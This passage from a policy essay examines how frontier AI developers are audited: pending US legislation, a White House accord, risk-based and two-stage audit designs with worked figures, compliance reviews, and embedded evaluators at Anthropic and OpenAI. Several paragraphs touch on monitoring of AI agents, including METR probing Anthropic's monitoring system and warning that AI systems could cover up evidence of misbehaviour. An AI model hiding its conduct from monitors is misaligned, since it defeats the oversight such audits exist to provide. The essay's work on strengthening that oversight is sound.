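so on a simple reading the model is acceptable. Many people would find a 4% chance of such a disaster intolerable whatever the benefits. The IVO also has to estimate those benefits, which is a strange job for a safety specialist and one where the developer's own forecasts could easily sway the answer.

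The consequences of a bad report are uncertain too. The company has 14 days to tell the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill fines companies for withholding access or failing to file these documents, but it doesn't directly fine them for leaving a danger in place. The Commerce Department could write rules requiring some corrections. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must notify the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend the model. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only after a new finding. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, argues that the government would see a great deal but could act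 only on large events.

The bill would also protect IVOs from liability for catastrophes caused by models they have assessed, except where their wilful misconduct leads to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work. But with this much, a merely careless IVO would risk little beyond its licence and reputation, so the government would have to be willing to revoke licences.

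Even if Congress passed the bill now, these assessments might not start for a long time. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. Existing companies would then have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the department first licensed one that could take on a client. That one-year period would not start if no qualified organisation applied for a licence.

Congress is not about to pass the bill. The House has sent it to two committees (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*), and it will lapse in January, when a new Congress begins, unless both chambers pass it first. Trahan is already preparing a new version. According to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors, but Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. At a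 panel in Washington on 1 December, neither a Utah lawmaker nor a privacy advocate expected a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary. No court can enforce it, and it sets no fine for a company that hires a lenient auditor or none at all.

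The accord's main advantage is that companies can act on it now, more than a year before the Illinois audits begin. But an auditor of internal controls can do the job without testing a model. A signatory could choose a brief review of its committee minutes or an audit as deep as METR's work at Anthropic, and call either one an external audit. The public would need to see the auditors' contracts and reports to know how much the accord has achieved.

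### Too little or too much

The weak-framework example is good evidence for critics who think these laws ask too little. They can also point to Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that has to commission an audit. By contrast, a very large developer that broke the FRONTIER Act's assessment rules every day for a year could owe $365 million for a single continuing violation. That is more than a fifth of the average yearly revenue of the smallest company in that tier, and would be much harder to treat as a business expense.

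Supporters of the Illinois law can reply that auditors already know how to do a compliance audit. Asking them whether a model is "safe enough" before anyone has agreed what that means might produce confident opinions with little basis. This is a fair reason to begin with compliance, but it doesn't justify a report that leaves readers to assume the framework was adequate. It would take the auditor almost no extra work to say what they had not examined.

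Letting developers choose their own auditors is harder to defend. Illinois bars financial ties and fees that depend on the result, but neither rule stops a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor. Keith reports that Utah lawmakers are considering how to prevent this conflict of interest if they make audits compulsory. The FRONTIER Act would require assessors to be screened before a company could hire them and a government watchdog to report every year on their independence. These precautions are useful, but the Gujarat trial is a reason to go further and take the choice of auditor away from the company.

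Industry critics worry about cost and confusion. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, told the Washington panel that lawmakers should first define what an AI audit would measure and against which standard. He also warned that conflicting state rules could be especially expensive for small businesses. His first point is strong, because companies can't prepare properly for an audit if each auditor interprets "substantial compliance" differently. Lawmakers could address it by funding work on standards while the first audits are under way, instead of delaying audits until the standards are finished.

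The worry about small businesses mostly doesn't apply to these laws. Illinois requires audits and safety frameworks only of companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would require audits only of companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. Smaller companies that train frontier models would still have lighter duties, such as publishing a report on each new model and reporting critical safety incidents, but few small businesses could afford to train such a model. Congressman Scott Franklin defended the bill as covering only a "handful of companies" in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. A $1 million audit would cost any company that Illinois covers less than 0.2% of its yearly revenue. Staff time and delays could cost much more, but an Illinois audit need not delay a release because the auditor can't stop one.

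Schruers's association has also estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the association's assumptions about how quickly people would adopt AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of very little use for judging how much a yearly audit would burden a few very large companies.

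A single federal standard would reduce duplication. Illinois's act would let developers follow a federal law instead if the state judged that law's audits at least as strict as its own. The dispute is over whether states could still demand more. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding new duties in frontier AI auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting. Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said of an earlier draft in June that it would turn a minimum standard for state laws into a "federal ceiling", according to ArcaMax.

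Trahan's outline of 19 November answers this objection by letting states keep laws that protect people more than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. Companies might then still face several sets of rules, and someone would have to decide which audits are more protective, which isn't always obvious. For example, a state might require a monthly audit that covers only documents, while the federal law requires one every six months with access to models and staff. The federal audit would be less frequent but far more likely to find a dangerous model that the documents leave out.

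## Ways to combine light checks with deep audits

A regulator can require both a monthly look at a company's documents and a thorough inspection of its models twice a year, and use the documents to help decide what the inspectors examine. This only works if the light check can reveal some sign of the danger, and the most serious dangers may leave no such sign.

### Letting risk decide the depth

The simplest combination is to audit the most dangerous systems deeply and the rest lightly. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 only for the leading developers, and the FRONTIER Act bases audit depth on company size. Gomez and colleagues describe how internal auditors in other industries apply the same idea within one organisation. These auditors list everything they could examine, assess the risks, and ask the board to approve a plan that concentrates on the worst risks instead of visiting each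 department in turn. At an AI developer, auditors might spend three months on the agents that write the company's code and three days on its image filter.

Stein and colleagues suggest four reasons to put an audit's quality ahead of its speed and cost. The risks may be poorly understood, the harm may fall on outsiders, the company's claims may be hard to verify, or the evidence may be sensitive. All four plausibly apply to frontier AI, but not equally to every system a developer runs.

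The weakness is that someone has to estimate the risk before the audit, usually from information the company supplies. If managers describe a powerful internal model as a minor research tool, it will get the three-day check. Regulators can use measures that are harder to manipulate, such as the computing power used in training, but these are crude. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed legal thresholds based on computing power, with a review at least once a year. Thresholds based on what a model can do would eventually replace these, because dangerous models will probably need less computing power in future.

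Thresholds based on ability would be better targeted, but a developer could then avoid a deep audit by scoring low on a test. It would be safer to keep both kinds of threshold and do a deep audit of any system that crosses either one.

### A cheap screen before an expensive audit

Another approach is to check every system lightly and deeply audit only the suspicious ones. The EU's Code uses lighter-touch evaluations in this way. An example with invented figures shows how much this can save.

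Suppose five of 100 systems each have a serious flaw. A deep audit costs $1 million and finds the flaw 80% of the time when there is one. Deep audits of all 100 systems would cost $100 million and find four of the five flaws on average.

A screen costs $50,000 per system. It flags 60% of the flawed systems and, by mistake, 20% of the sound ones, so the number that go on to a deep audit is

0.6 × 5 + 0.2 × 95 = 3 + 19 = 22.

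In total, screening costs $5 million and the deep audits cost $22 million. The deep audits find 80% of the three flaws that reach them, or 2.4 on average.

| | Deep audits of all systems | Screen first, then deep audits | Deep audits of 27 systems chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total cost** | $100 million | $27 million | $27 million |
| **Deep audits** | 100 | 22 | 27 |
| **Flaws found, on average** | 4 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
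| **Cost per flaw found** | $25 million | $11 million | $25 million |

With a budget of $27 million, screening finds more than twice as many flaws as choosing systems to audit at random. Auditing everything would find another 1.6 flaws for another $73 million, or about $46 million each. If a missed flaw would do more damage than that on average, the extra audits are worth the money, and screening makes sense only when money or auditors are too scarce to audit everything.

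The scheme does much worse if the most dangerous flaws are the ones the screen cannot see. Suppose it always catches three of the five flaws and never catches the other two. It still catches 60% of flawed systems, so every figure in the table stays the same. But suppose each of the three visible flaws would cause $10 million of damage and each of the two hidden ones $1 billion. If companies fix whatever the auditors find, the results are:

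- deep audits of all systems prevent 0.8 × (3 × $10 million + 2 × $1 billion), or about $1.6 billion of damage, for $100 million;
- the two-stage scheme prevents 0.8 × 3 × $10 million, or $24 million of damage, for $27 million.

The two-stage scheme now costs more than it saves. A regulator who counted only the flaws found would still think it a success, because it finds 60% as many as auditing everything would.

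This worry is realistic because the cheapest screens will probably be automated conversations with a model, which can't reveal a second model that managers are hiding.

Regulators can partly remedy this by auditing a few systems that passed the screen. If auditors pick eight of the 78 at random, they have about an 8% chance of finding each hidden flaw [8/78 × 0.8]. On average, that prevents $164 million of damage for $8 million. The random audits also help show the regulator what the screen misses, which more screening would not. If auditors find a serious flaw this way, the regulator should stop trusting the screen for that kind of danger.

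Screening saves the most work when there are many systems and few auditors. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, using a screen to excuse a whole company from a deep audit would add a lot of risk for little saved work. Screening makes more sense inside each company, where auditors must choose among many model versions and internal tools.

### Checking each part as often as it changes

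Auditors can also match how often they run each check to how quickly its findings go out of date. Gomez and colleagues divide a developer into three layers and judge how quickly assurance about each goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues propose automated monitoring of whatever changes fast, reviews after major events such as a release or a serious incident, and periodic deep assessments of parts that change more slowly, such as governance and safety culture. The last column of the table combines the two proposals.

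| Layer | How fast findings go out of date | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| **The model:** its abilities and behaviour | Fast, as users find new ways around its safeguards | Automated tests after every change, and deeper tests before a major release |
| **The systems around it:** access controls, logs, monitoring | More slowly | Automatic alerts when settings change, and occasional attempts to break in |
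| **Governance:** who can approve, delay or stop a release | Slowest | Long interviews and a review of records, perhaps once a year |

Checking all three together costs the most, but Gomez and colleagues argue that a failure in one layer may then show up in another. Suppose the yearly interviews suggest that staff always test a model before using it, but the access logs show that engineers used one model a week before it was tested. Comparing the two would expose a problem that neither check would have exposed alone.

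Constant monitoring depends on the quality of its data, so the monitor itself needs a periodic deep audit. If a dashboard shows no problems for a year, the AI agents may have behaved well, or the monitor may have missed what they did. In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR warned in October that AI systems could start to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and that developers should therefore protect their monitoring tools as carefully as any other critical security system.

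Even the parts that usually change slowly can change quickly. A company can rewrite its safety framework or dismiss the head of its safety team in an afternoon. Events like these should bring the yearly review forward, and the auditor, not the company, should decide which ones are important enough.

### Certificates that lapse

Developers can keep displaying a certificate long after the audited system has changed. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. For example, an auditor might conclude that a chatbot can't reliably help with cyberattacks as long as the company keeps the same model, leaves the filter on and keeps the chatbot off the internet. If the company adds a web browser, customers can no longer rely on that finding.

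This makes the company, which knows when its system changes, responsible for keeping assurance current. It also gives the company a reason to call a major change minor. The auditor should therefore define in advance which changes count as major and, if possible, receive automatic notice of them.

If the definition is too broad, the certificate lapses so often that customers learn to ignore it. The company may also put off fixing a security hole because the fix would void the certificate. Letting each finding lapse separately would reduce this problem. The new browser would cancel the finding about cyberattacks but not the one about protecting the model's weights, and the auditor could return for a few days of tests instead of starting again.

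### Compliance reviews, from minimal to comprehensive

A developer's safety framework usually changes less often than its models, so checking whether the developer follows it is one of the easier audits to keep current. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) argues for such reviews, which Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had already committed to commission. The paper distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and how the company carries it out are good enough to control the risks.

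Homewood and colleagues break the design of a review into six practical questions and suggest minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches. The example below is a company that promises not to let anyone copy a model's weights without approval from two managers. The answers are invented for this example, not taken from their work, but they show how much the choice of approach could matter.

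| | Minimal | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who reviews?** | An accounting firm | An accounting firm and security specialists | A joint team that a regulator has approved |
| **What do they see?** | The written rule and a sample of approvals | The access logs and the staff who use them | The live system |
| **How do they judge compliance?** | Each sampled approval has two signatures | Every copy in the logs has an approval | They try to copy the weights without approval |
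| **What does the public learn?** | That the review took place | The main findings | The full report, apart from justified redactions |
| **What follows a breach?** | A letter to management | A report to the board and a deadline | No new release until the company fixes it |
| **When does it happen?** | Once | Every year | Every year, and after a security incident |

The minimal review would catch a manager who forgot to sign, but not an engineer who copied the weights without asking anyone, because there would be no approval form to sample. The more ambitious review would catch the engineer if the logs were complete, and the comprehensive one would test whether the logs were complete. None of the three would establish whether two signatures are enough protection against, say, a foreign intelligence service.

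A company could start with the minimal form while auditors gain experience, and commit to dates for moving to stricter forms. Without those dates, the minimal form may become permanent. The company could still tell customers that outsiders had reviewed its compliance, and few would ask how the review was done.

An adequacy review can also be fairly light if it covers only one subject. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section of an Anthropic risk report on automating AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small, the questions weren't detailed enough, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. A compliance reviewer might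 only have confirmed that Anthropic published the report on time.

METR later reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report separately, and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Splitting a report this way lets a few specialists examine their parts in depth without having to understand the whole company. But someone still has to check for dangers that no single chapter covers.

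### A fixed process and a free choice of method

Brundage and colleagues propose standard steps for an audit and a standard structure for its report, but would let the auditor choose the tests and change the scope if something unexpected turns up. Every report would state its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, so readers could see what the auditor had skipped. The company could correct factual errors before publication but not influence the conclusions. It may be hard to tell a factual correction from an argument about the conclusions, so the process should set a deadline for the company's comments.

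The case for this design depends on whether auditors use their freedom well. Some of the best evidence comes from *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues' later study of the extra inspections in Gujarat. Officials normally chose which plants to inspect, but the extra inspections were assigned at random.

The randomly assigned inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections officials had chosen, which helps explain why the extra visits achieved so little. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to build a model of how officials choose. They estimated that half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while the plants that officials expected to be dirtiest could get ten. In their simulations, inspections that officials chose cut about three times as much pollution as the same number assigned at random.

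The threefold difference is an estimate from a model, not a direct comparison, and it depends on how much officials knew about the plants. They had inspected many of the plants before, and a dirty factory is often easy to recognise. An AI auditor visiting a developer for the first time may have little idea where the worst problem is. Discretion should become more valuable as the auditor learns about the company, which is an argument for repeated visits.

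In the two Gujarat studies, random assignment improved audits but weakened inspections. The audits improved because plants could no longer pick lenient auditors, while the inspections suffered because officials who knew where to look could no longer choose which plants to visit. An AI audit law could apply both lessons by having someone other than the company choose the auditor and letting the auditor choose what to investigate.

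Auditors can also use their discretion to choose systems that won't upset the company. Reserving a small part of the audit for randomly chosen systems would guard against this. If an auditor's own choices turn up fewer problems than the random ones, the auditor is either inexperienced or looking in the wrong places on purpose.

### Auditing the auditors

If nobody checks the auditors, a company can look for a careless one. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. The new body would be a non-profit that could punish bad auditors, for instance by revoking their accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Brundage and colleagues also want tiered accreditation, so that an expert in biological weapons wouldn't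 automatically qualify to audit cybersecurity.

Even occasional checks could deter careless audits. Suppose the overseer repeats one audit in ten, chosen at random. An auditor who does five careless audits a year then has a 65% chance of having at least one repeated within two years [1 − 0.9^10]. If the penalty is losing the right to work, that risk is a strong reason to be careful. The checks cost far less than giving every company a second audit.

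The overseer would have to recruit from the same few hundred specialists as the auditors and developers, so some of its staff would end up judging former colleagues. If it has too few experts, it will probably check whether auditors filled in their forms instead of whether they were right. It may also have the same blind spots as the auditors, and if everyone relies on the same flawed test, repeating it will confirm the wrong answer.

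Government approval of standards gives the overseer legitimacy but could slow it down, and Brundage and colleagues want it to innovate as fast as private companies do. The overseer could have both legitimacy and speed if officials approved lasting rules, such as who may interview staff, and let it choose the technical methods.

Public bodies can also do part of the audit themselves. Stein and colleagues found that for cybersecurity at American nuclear plants, the plants' own staff help collect the evidence, while public bodies judge it and check the auditors. AI audits could be divided similarly, because insiders know where the evidence is and someone more independent can decide what it means.

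### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company for a long time. They can follow routine work with little disruption and investigate in depth when something looks wrong, without negotiating a new contract. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed them for every frontier developer as the first of three steps towards slowing AI development (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). He argued that a promise to slow down is only verifiable if outsiders can see whether the company is keeping it.

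The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes the co-founder as saying they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company does what it claims. This work includes much of what an AAL-2 auditor is supposed to do.

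Anthropic immediately committed to employee-like access for outside evaluators, promising them the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Sam Altman called such access a good idea and said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

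Amodei's model is banking, where regulators sometimes place their own supervisors inside a bank. The argument is that a large bank knows its risks better than any outsider, so someone has to examine them from inside. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The most important difference is probably that bank examiners work for a public authority with legal powers, while Anthropic chose its evaluators and could ask them to leave.

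### What the two companies did next

Keeping the promises proved difficult. In The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Reuters quotes people familiar with the talks who said both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. The companies feared that embedded staff could take trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

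Both companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic said the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information redacted, not to approve full reports.

Ten days later Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, the closest yet to what Amodei had promised. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the six METR evaluators as they would with a colleague, according to Clubic. METR can't see customer data or legally privileged material, CNA reports, but it can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed.

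The ban on customer data prevents METR from comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in conversations with customers. METR may be able to use records of Anthropic's own staff using the model, but staff aren't typical customers. Anthropic could reduce the problem by giving METR anonymised samples of customer conversations.

Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, including SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. Testing a new partner before trusting it with secrets is reasonable, but an evaluator who hopes for more access has a reason to avoid upsetting the company. A fixed probation period would be better than leaving the decision entirely to Anthropic.

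The choice of Accenture is harder to defend. Anthropic named the company its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. According to Clubic, Anthropic itself requires evaluators to have no financial or operational dependence on it. A group of evaluators has published an open letter against this kind of commercial tie.

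OpenAI's agreements with four organisations in November were narrower than Altman's pledge. METR had proposed a broad survey but will examine misaligned behaviour in a single large training run. Transluce may not publish its results about models that only employees use. According to Mowshowitz, the main audience for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers. These investigations are useful, but OpenAI's staff set the boundaries of each one in advance, so an evaluator who notices something odd elsewhere in the company has no clear right to pursue it.

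Shortly before these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI rejects this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If that is true, the dismissals may restrict what evaluators learn more than any clause in their contracts does.

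### Capture and redaction

Maurice Chiodo doubts that embedded evaluators can stay impartial. He told Krywko that they get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and find it hard to criticise people who have become almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

Chiodo also says that auditors mainly need access to people, even though he fears that this contact will compromise them. Auditors need to talk to engineers to learn what to look for, but if they talk every day, they may start to share the engineers' assumptions.

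METR's record is some evidence against the most pessimistic view. In May 2026 it published an unfavourable review of Anthropic's risk report, even though it had non-public access and presumably hoped for more access. However, METR wrote that review before any of its staff had desks at Anthropic. Capture through familiarity would develop slowly, and that arrangement began only in October.

The two critics also object to redaction. Amodei's proposal lets Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

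Chiodo's objection goes too far, because an unredacted report on how to steal a model's weights could help a thief. Edwards's point is stronger. The details of how a company trains a model may be both a valuable secret and the reason the model is dangerous, so Anthropic could remove them for commercial reasons and stay within its own rules. If METR used its right to object in public, readers would know that something was missing, but they still couldn't judge whether it was important.

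### Possible safeguards

Rotating evaluators would limit familiarity, but it would also lose knowledge of the company that takes months to acquire. Gradual rotation would lose less. If a team of six replaced one member every three months, each person would stay for 18 months and five experienced colleagues could teach each newcomer. Evaluators could also collect evidence inside the company and let colleagues who have never worked there write the conclusions.

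Anthropic has done something a little like this to protect secrets. METR staff who work with the company on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. That reduces leaks, but it also leaves the embedded team with fewer colleagues who could tell them they have become too close to the company. METR could let one or two senior people outside the company read everything and challenge the team's conclusions. Forbidding evaluators to work at two developers at once would also protect secrets, but it would make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

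Embedded evaluators, like other auditors, should not depend on money from the company they evaluate, and anyone with other business there should be ineligible. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has suggested a system for rating and assigning evaluators. This could prevent auditor shopping if an independent body ran it.

Employees need protection too. In October METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about limits on access. Private interviews are of little use if employees risk their jobs by speaking frankly, so a contract should also state what they may tell an evaluator without permission. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research partly addresses how to publish what employees say. Apollo can use information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses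 to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

All of these arrangements are voluntary, and a company could end them after one damaging report. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes both auditing and embedded evaluators in an outline for legislation. A law could give evaluators a right of access that the company can't withdraw. It could also let a public official read the unredacted report and overrule a redaction that hides a danger instead of a secret.
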